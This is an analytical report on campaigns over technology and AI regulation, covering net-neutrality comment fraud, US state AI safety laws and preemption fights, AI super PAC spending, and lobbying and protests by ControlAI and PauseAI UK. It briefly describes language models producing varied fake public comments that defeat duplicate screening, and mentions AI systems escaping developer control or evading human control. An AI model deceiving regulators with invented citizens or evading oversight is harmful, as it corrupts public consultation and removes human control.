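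Researchers could still recover some of what real people thought. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Singel (2018) examined about 800,000 comments whose wording set them apart from form letters and fraud, and reported that 99.7 percent opposed repeal. That figure comes from reading 1,000 of the comments, all but three of which opposed repeal (Education Week, 2018). A study paid for by the broadband industry reached almost the same result, 98.5 percent, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC explains why public support for net neutrality won't stop repeal*. People who write their own comments care unusually strongly, so neither figure measures national opinion.

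None of this affected the vote. On December 14, 2017, the FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. Four of the five commissioners had also voted on the rules in 2015, and each took the same side both times.

Pai defended the decision in letters to senators, which the FCC (2018) published. He wrote that the agency weighs the substance of comments rather than counting them, that it had never checked commenters' identities, and that the fake comments had no effect on the outcome. There is a good argument for weighing substance, because comment periods exist to collect facts and legal points, and a regulator that counted comments would reward whoever sent the most.

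But the approach favours people who can afford lawyers. According to Vice, the final order cited no consumer comments, and most organisations able to make the required legal arguments were telecoms companies. Gigi Sohn, an adviser to the previous chairman, argued in the Benton Institute's *Are net neutrality supporters wasting their time by filing comments* that even a short message from a busy person shows that they care about the issue.

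### Why only one campaign won

The two campaigns differed in several ways at once, so the pair alone cannot show which difference decided the results.

| | SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Net neutrality, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Elected members of Congress | Appointed commissioners |
| Their position beforehand | 424 of 535 had not declared one | Four of five had already voted on the rules |
| Approval needed for the change | House, Senate and president | Three commissioners |
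| Companies on the campaign's side | Most large internet companies | Many websites |
| Companies against it | Film and music companies | Internet providers |
| Form of the messages | Mostly calls and emails to a person's own representatives | Comments on a site that rarely checked identities |

In 2014 the FCC's Democratic chairman proposed fairly weak net neutrality rules, and the agency received nearly four million comments on the issue. He strengthened the rules after the comments arrived and Obama publicly asked for tougher ones. The agency, subject and method were the same as in 2017, but the chairman in 2014 was still open to persuasion. Obama's request may have mattered more than the comments, but the comparison suggests that a comment campaign can help only when the agency's majority has not made up its mind.

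Elected politicians were somewhat more responsive. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, with three Republicans joining the Democrats. The House never voted on the measure, so it failed.

Campaigners blocked SOPA but failed to preserve net neutrality. Both campaigns defended existing law, but they differed in how many people had to agree to change it. SOPA had to pass both chambers of Congress, so its opponents could stop it in either one. The FCC needed only three votes to repeal net neutrality, and undoing that decision required both chambers and the president. Campaigners who want a new AI safety law need the same series of approvals that SOPA's supporters did, while those who oppose an AI bill can stop it at any one of those stages.

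Companies were on both sides of both campaigns, so divisions within industry probably explain less of the different outcomes than they seem to. In 2017 technology companies promoted a day of protest that produced some 2 million comments, according to the Benton Institute's *Do Your FCC Comments Matter?*, but the biggest sites mostly posted messages of support instead of going dark. A blackout would have put more pressure on Congress, but it probably would not have changed the votes of FCC commissioners who had opposed the net neutrality rules since 2015.

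### The rules after 2017

The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, when Democrats again held the majority, but a federal appeals court suspended them that summer and struck them down on January 2, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025).

The case depended on how the law classifies internet access. The FCC can impose net neutrality only on a "telecommunications service", and has little power over an "information service". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that courts had accepted whichever label the FCC chose, because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. The appeals court then interpreted the law itself and decided that internet access is an information service. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't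 Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that four advocacy groups chose in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court because they expected to lose.

The same classification protects state laws. A federal agency generally cannot override state laws on a subject it has no authority over, so when the FCC gave up its power over broadband in 2017, it also gave up most of its power to override state broadband laws. California passed a strict net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court refused to block it in 2022 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). ETCentric's *California Backs Net Neutrality, Despite Recent Court Reversal* lists six other states with similar laws. The national campaign probably deserves some credit for these laws because it had made an obscure subject familiar, but Democrats controlled the legislatures in those states and might have acted anyway.

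The Trump administration has since also used broadband funding to put pressure on the states. In October 2025 the official in charge of a $42.45 billion broadband programme said that participating internet providers would be exempt from state net neutrality laws, according to Roth (2025) in Broadband Breakfast. In November 2026 California became the last state to accept its share, $1.4 billion, but disputed that condition, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the federal agency running the programme had not changed its position.

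### How fake comments devalue real ones

Fake comments almost certainly did not cause the repeal, because the FCC's majority was already settled. Their greater harm is that they obscure what the real comments show. Suppose that 4 million of the 2017 comments were genuine and that 90 percent of those supported net neutrality. Adding the 9.3 million fakes on that side and the 8.5 million on the other would reduce apparent support to 59 percent, which looks like a fairly even split. An official who wanted to ignore the real majority could then reasonably say that nobody knew what the public thought.

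Singel could reduce this problem by setting aside repeated text, because most of the fraud in 2017 relied on it. But on May 24, 2017, the FCC received a more careful batch of 86,237 comments in one second. No two were identical, although they shared the same structure and phrases. Farrell and Schneier warned in 2021, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, that AI would make convincing comments possible on a large scale. A language model can give each invented citizen a different story and a plausible argument, which defeats a search for duplicates and makes it harder to judge comments by their substance instead of their number.

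Officials now report this problem, though few cases are proven. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials in California asked prosecutors to investigate more than 20,000 allegedly AI-generated comments to air quality regulators, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). One of the two campaigns they wanted investigated used an AI-powered platform called Speak4 on behalf of an industry coalition. Advocates told CleanTechnica (2026) that residents had found emails in their names that they never wrote. The Sierra Club, which sent the officials' letter, supports the rules at issue, so the accusations come from one side of the dispute.

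Federal agencies are having similar trouble. Oliver's *The IRS Can't Tell Who's Real Anymore* describes a congressional watchdog's finding that the tax agency has no reliable way to tell AI-written comments from human ones. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

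Screening comments for AI text could remove real opinions and let fake ones through. A nurse might use a chatbot to tidy up a comment that expresses her own opinion, while a human contractor can type out a fake one. Checking that each commenter exists and agreed to take part would address the fraud more directly, but it would deter some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees criticising their own industry.

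Legislators are better placed to spot fake messages because they mainly care about people in their own districts and can call them back. Even so, the broadband campaign also sent Congress about half a million fake letters. As convincing text becomes easier to produce, a campaign about AI may do better with a few hundred constituents who will speak to a legislator's staff than with a million emails. In the Michigan experiment, a few dozen calls were enough to change votes.

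## The fight over state AI laws in the United States

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI. The main binding rules came from states such as California and New York, where Democrats hold the legislature and the governorship. AI companies that disliked these rules asked the federal government to override them, usually arguing that a company builds a model once and sells it everywhere, so fifty sets of rules make little sense. Most polls found majority support for regulation, but officials did not always side with the majority.

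### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have legally required AI developers to try to prevent disasters. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

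Those who mobilised were mostly organised groups and well-known people. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, more than 100 employees of AI companies and many Hollywood figures supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

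Poll results depended heavily on who wrote the question. Three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 59 to 70 percent of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would create a new agency and could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines. It found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Most voters probably liked the idea of testing dangerous systems and had no firm view of the bill.

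Companies had more influence on the wording. In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes Anthropic had proposed. He dropped the planned agency and, in most cases, the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large companies kept opposing it.

The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people used the models. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, on subjects such as deepfakes.

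### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the clause was there.

The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget measure but excludes clauses with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Republicans held 53 seats and could pass the bill without Democratic votes, but reconciliation also let any senator force a separate vote on removing the ban. If every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

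The most important of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups objected that companies could use this condition to challenge the exempted laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, saying the clause could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

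Far fewer senators had opposed the ban than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. Many of the last senators to join the majority did so because so many others already had, as in Granovetter's model of crowd behavior.

The evidence of influence is strongest for child-safety and parents' groups, because Blackburn changed her mind within about a day of their objections and named children among her reasons. Musicians are probably the reason Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was bargaining over the clause at all. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the ban, and the governors made it safer for Republican senators to defy their leaders. Each of these groups had something specific to lose, usually a state law that it had passed, enforced or wanted.

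Pressure from the general public probably mattered less. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that voters opposed the ban by about three to one, but they presumably felt much the same in May, when the House passed it. Between the House and Senate votes, the organised opposition grew and senators got the chance to vote on the ban by itself. Public opinion still helped, since few senators can have expected to lose votes by removing the ban. The risk of extinction played little part in the debate.

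### What California conceded and New York copied

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. One of the group's leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report emphasized disclosure much more than liability. Wiener built SB 53 around the report's ideas, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto, saying it balanced public protection with a thriving industry.

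| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
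| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only the largest models and concentrates on the richest companies, so his objection explains little of why he signed the later bill. Wiener gave up the legal responsibility for preventing harm, the shutdown requirement and the audits, which would have burdened companies far more than publishing documents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Meta fought it less hard than they had fought SB 1047, partly because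 large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Public opinion probably did not cause the concessions, since a majority supported even the stronger bill in the AI Policy Institute's polls.

The campaign for SB 1047 probably deserves some credit for SB 53. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had no veto to explain and less reason to commission the report. SB 53 also made modest progress by turning voluntary promises into duties that California can enforce.

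New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Supporters cited a poll that found 84 percent of New Yorkers in favour. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken the bill, while more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged.

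New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California while the federal government lagged. Her decision weakened AI companies' complaint about conflicting state rules, but it also made the more lenient text the standard for both states.

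### Overriding the states without a statute

On December 11, 2025, days before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order directing his administration to fight such laws. Republican leaders had just failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. The order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can sue states and try to withhold funds, but he cannot repeal their laws.

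In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on these claims as something to watch for.

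Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026. The original law, passed in 2024, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating when they helped make important decisions, such as whom to hire. After Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had publicly expressed reservations when he signed the original law and the state had already delayed it, so Colorado might well have weakened it anyway.

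The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft would have done so for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

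The FRONTIER Act leaves state protections for minors in place. Its drafters may have learned in 2025 that they could not pass preemption without exempting such laws.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). On October 16 Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating among lawmakers, and many safety advocates thought it did not meet Anthropic's own standard.

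Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the leaked bill would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. Companies could have paid their own evaluators, who would have needed no licence.

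Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law while sparing child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. That would have left only Congress able to strengthen the rules, and Congress had gone years without passing any.

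Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's draft bill made him "viscerally angry". Within four days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called its preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino wrote that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

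Cimino also defended preemption on practical grounds, arguing that some members of Congress are reluctant to support any AI bill that does not limit regulation somewhere. That is a fair point, because a national law would also protect people in states that would never pass their own. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had promised to accept preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that this was not one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

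The critics Anthropic responded to were mostly specialists, and the timing leaves little doubt that they prompted the response. Criticism from safety advocates probably hurts Anthropic more than it would hurt Meta, because Anthropic has built its reputation on caution. But the company promised only to revise a discussion draft.

### What the super PACs bought

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Much of their political spending went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates' campaigns.

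The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Meta set up separate super PACs to oppose strict rules in the states (Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*).

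Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the rival network, Public First, to support stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, and the pro-regulation side was not really a grassroots campaign.

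By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its target, without getting a supporter of light regulation in his place.

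Leading the Future then mostly avoided competitive races. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. One campaign finance researcher told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems. The network may also have preferred to build relationships with likely winners.

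AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Those figures are a poor guide to AI's influence because they include $64 million that the crypto industry spent on Ohio's Senate race. The table shows some of the races that drew AI money, with figures from Stan and White.

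| Race | AI super PAC spending | What the group wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | Lighter rules | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Bores | Stronger rules | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lighter rules | Graham lost |
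| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Lighter rules | Buckhout lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout | Stronger rules | Buckhout lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Stronger rules | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Stronger rules | Evans lost |
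| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Stronger rules | Ricketts won |

The November results followed party lines much more closely than positions on AI policy. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

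### Whether AI decided the midterms

AI was probably not a deciding issue for most voters in the 2026 midterms. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail, and its salience in Gallup's polls was still very low in September. The best argument that AI affected the results concerns data centres. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped shape key races. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. But Democrats also won Senate seats where AI groups spent very little, so Andrews might have won without the nickname.

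The election still changed the prospects for state laws. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. Technology companies mainly want a national law to protect them from the strictest states, and floor preemption would not do that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the companies had already lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

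If Congress adopts a floor, a large part of the reason will be the new Democratic majority, which voters elected mainly because of issues other than AI. The advocates who preserved state laws through 2025 and 2026 would also deserve some credit, because a floor protects only the stricter laws that states have passed and kept. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

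## Lobbying and protest in Britain

While American campaigners had state laws to defend, British campaigners had only the Labour government's promise to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which it had not done by December 2026. Two groups have put pressure on Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, sends staff to brief lawmakers individually and ask them to sign a public statement. PauseAI UK, a branch of an international group that wants a global pause on advanced AI development, organises volunteers to protest and write to members of Parliament (MPs).

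### From first contact to signature

ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament when it started approaching British politicians in December 2024. About three of its 9 to 15 employees worked on this. The fullest account of the results is an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, with figures up to May 5, 2026.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| First contact | No figure |
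| Briefing | More than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office |
| Signature | 125 lawmakers: 93 at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland |
| Public statement | 20 statements about extinction risk |
| Parliamentary action | Two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment |

About 48.5 percent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate is high, but politicians who agree to meet about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatories presumably signed by email or before their briefing began, so they needed little persuading.

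The statement is milder than ControlAI's own aims and does not mention a ban. It notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national security, and calls for the regulation that the government had already promised. lgonza considers this a demanding request, and few politicians anywhere had signed a text about extinction before. But Labour MPs who signed were mostly asking their own party to keep its promise to regulate.

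ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers has slowed. The group passed 100 supporters in December 2025, according to California Insider, and five months later it had 125, so the average number of new supporters fell from about eight a month to five. In late July, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125". The group may have run out of easily persuaded lawmakers, or its staff may have turned to helping existing supporters act.

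### Debates, an amendment and a bill

On January 8, 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked the government how it would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Westminster Brief, *Lord Fairfax of Cameron*), and Hunt thanked it for its support.

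Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI and saw two debates in a month as a sign of growing concern, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The debates are better evidence of ControlAI's reach than of growing concern, because the group had helped the peers who opened both.

Debates of this kind do not end in a vote. The minister who replied to Hunt argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Days later another government spokesman, Lord Leong, told peers that regulations already applied and that ministers would legislate "where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *AI Superintelligence Debate*).

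In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, worked with ControlAI to draft an amendment to a cyber security bill, which he then proposed. The amendment would have let the government give itself the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise a computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored the amendment, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

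The amendment does not seem to have made it into the bill. On June 16 the Commons considered it in a single debate with more than a dozen other proposed clauses, on subjects from election security to food retailers (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By August the bill had moved to the Lords, where Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to find out whether one of the bill's main definitions covered chatbots (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

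Sobel went further on September 8 with a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted the bill and announced it on September 7, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation post therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have contributed to what followed. On September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

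The next stage of Sobel's bill was due on November 13. On November 19, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber, and he was still calling for binding rules. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him citing the engineer who had left Anthropic.

ControlAI deserves much of the credit for the January debates, the amendment and the bill. It wrote or helped to write the texts, and the peers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate its help, acknowledged it. Without the group, individual lawmakers would probably still have raised the subject in 2026, but less often and with fewer detailed proposals.

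### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's outreach one of the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns in recent British politics, and they recommend giving it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. They disclose this, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft.

They compared it with eight other campaigns, on subjects from climate change to Palestinian rights. The three below are the most useful for judging speed. Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The last column shows yearly recruitment divided by the number of staff who dealt with lawmakers.

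| Campaign | Supporters | Per year | Staff dealing with lawmakers | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

lgonza uses the first row. The second is a fairer comparison, because the other three campaigns counted only members of the national Parliament, and politicians in Edinburgh or Cardiff cannot vote on a Westminster bill. On that basis ControlAI is still quick for a newcomer with an unfamiliar cause, but it is no more efficient than Zero Hour, which relies on pressure from constituents. The comparison is rough in any case. Supporters of the Big Ask signed a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little, while ControlAI's supporters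 endorsed a claim that many of their colleagues found strange.

Nobody yet knows whether ControlAI's signatures predict votes, because its supporters have not had to vote on its proposals. About 46 supporters were MPs in May 2026, or 7 percent of the Commons. The Big Ask had signatures from 64 percent of MPs and letters from about 200,000 people. lgonza also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns for comparison, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often a group collects many signatures but achieves nothing.

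A campaign can also lose signatories at an election. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 when the Conservatives lost power in 2024. ControlAI is less vulnerable to such a loss because its supporters come from several parties.

### Whom ministers meet

In Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time and usually has the votes to reject an amendment, so a campaign for a new law eventually needs ministers' support. AI companies meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. Using official records covering October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with the campaign group ControlAI.

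The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 350 meetings about AI, 314 of them with industry. Google and its AI division, DeepMind, had more of these meetings than all non-industry organisations combined.

These figures do not show that companies wrote the policy. Ministers have good reasons to meet firms that might invest in Britain, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on ordinary MPs and peers. MPs do not have to disclose their own meetings, so nobody knows how much the companies lobbied them. But the count suggests why 125 signatures led to debates but no government bill, since most signatories had no power to introduce one.

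### PauseAI UK's letter and marches

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, starting with a server on the chat service Discord. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, write in the fundraising appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the organisation spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries in its first three years. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. In early 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up to events.

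Pause AI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, including its current director, Joseph Miller (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In June 2025 about 75 people protested there. Two months later, 63 British politicians signed the group's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. *Time* magazine reported that the company had not let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

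Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but Google may have planned to do this anyway or may have been responding to the press coverage. Even so, this is the closest either group has come to changing what an AI company does.

PauseAI UK also lobbies. In December 2025 it proposed and helped organise a debate in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber of the Commons, and three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment from the group to the cyber security bill. Another amendment, debated on June 16 and much like an idea the group had been promoting, would have required officials to tell the AI Security Institute about certain cyber incidents involving AI.

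Two of the three, Mohamed and Ben Lake, also co-sponsored the shutdown amendment that ControlAI had helped draft. Both groups depend partly on the same few MPs, so it is hard to say which group persuaded which MP. Neither method works every time. When PauseAI UK showed a documentary about California's SB 1047 in Parliament, only two MPs and one peer came.

The protests have grown. On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, asking the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with harms that AI already causes.

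Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days of Coxon's post in September, according to Foot. Its rally on November 21 drew about 1,000 people. Even if everyone at the rally had signed up in those days, they would be at most 5 percent of the people who did. There was a similar gap in the Netherlands in the 1980s between the number of people who opposed missiles and the number who marched against them.

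Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined a separate march to Downing Street organised by Pull the Plug and the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) describes demands for state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Some of these marchers may have had little interest in superintelligence, so adding them to PauseAI UK's total would exaggerate support for a pause.

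### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK has said that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. If attendance grows from N₁ to N₂ in t months, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁)

The answer depends heavily on how one counts the people at the February march. About half of the 300 may have come with Pull the Plug, though Miller thinks more than 150 would count as PauseAI supporters.

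| Period | Attendance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 75 to 300 | 4 months |
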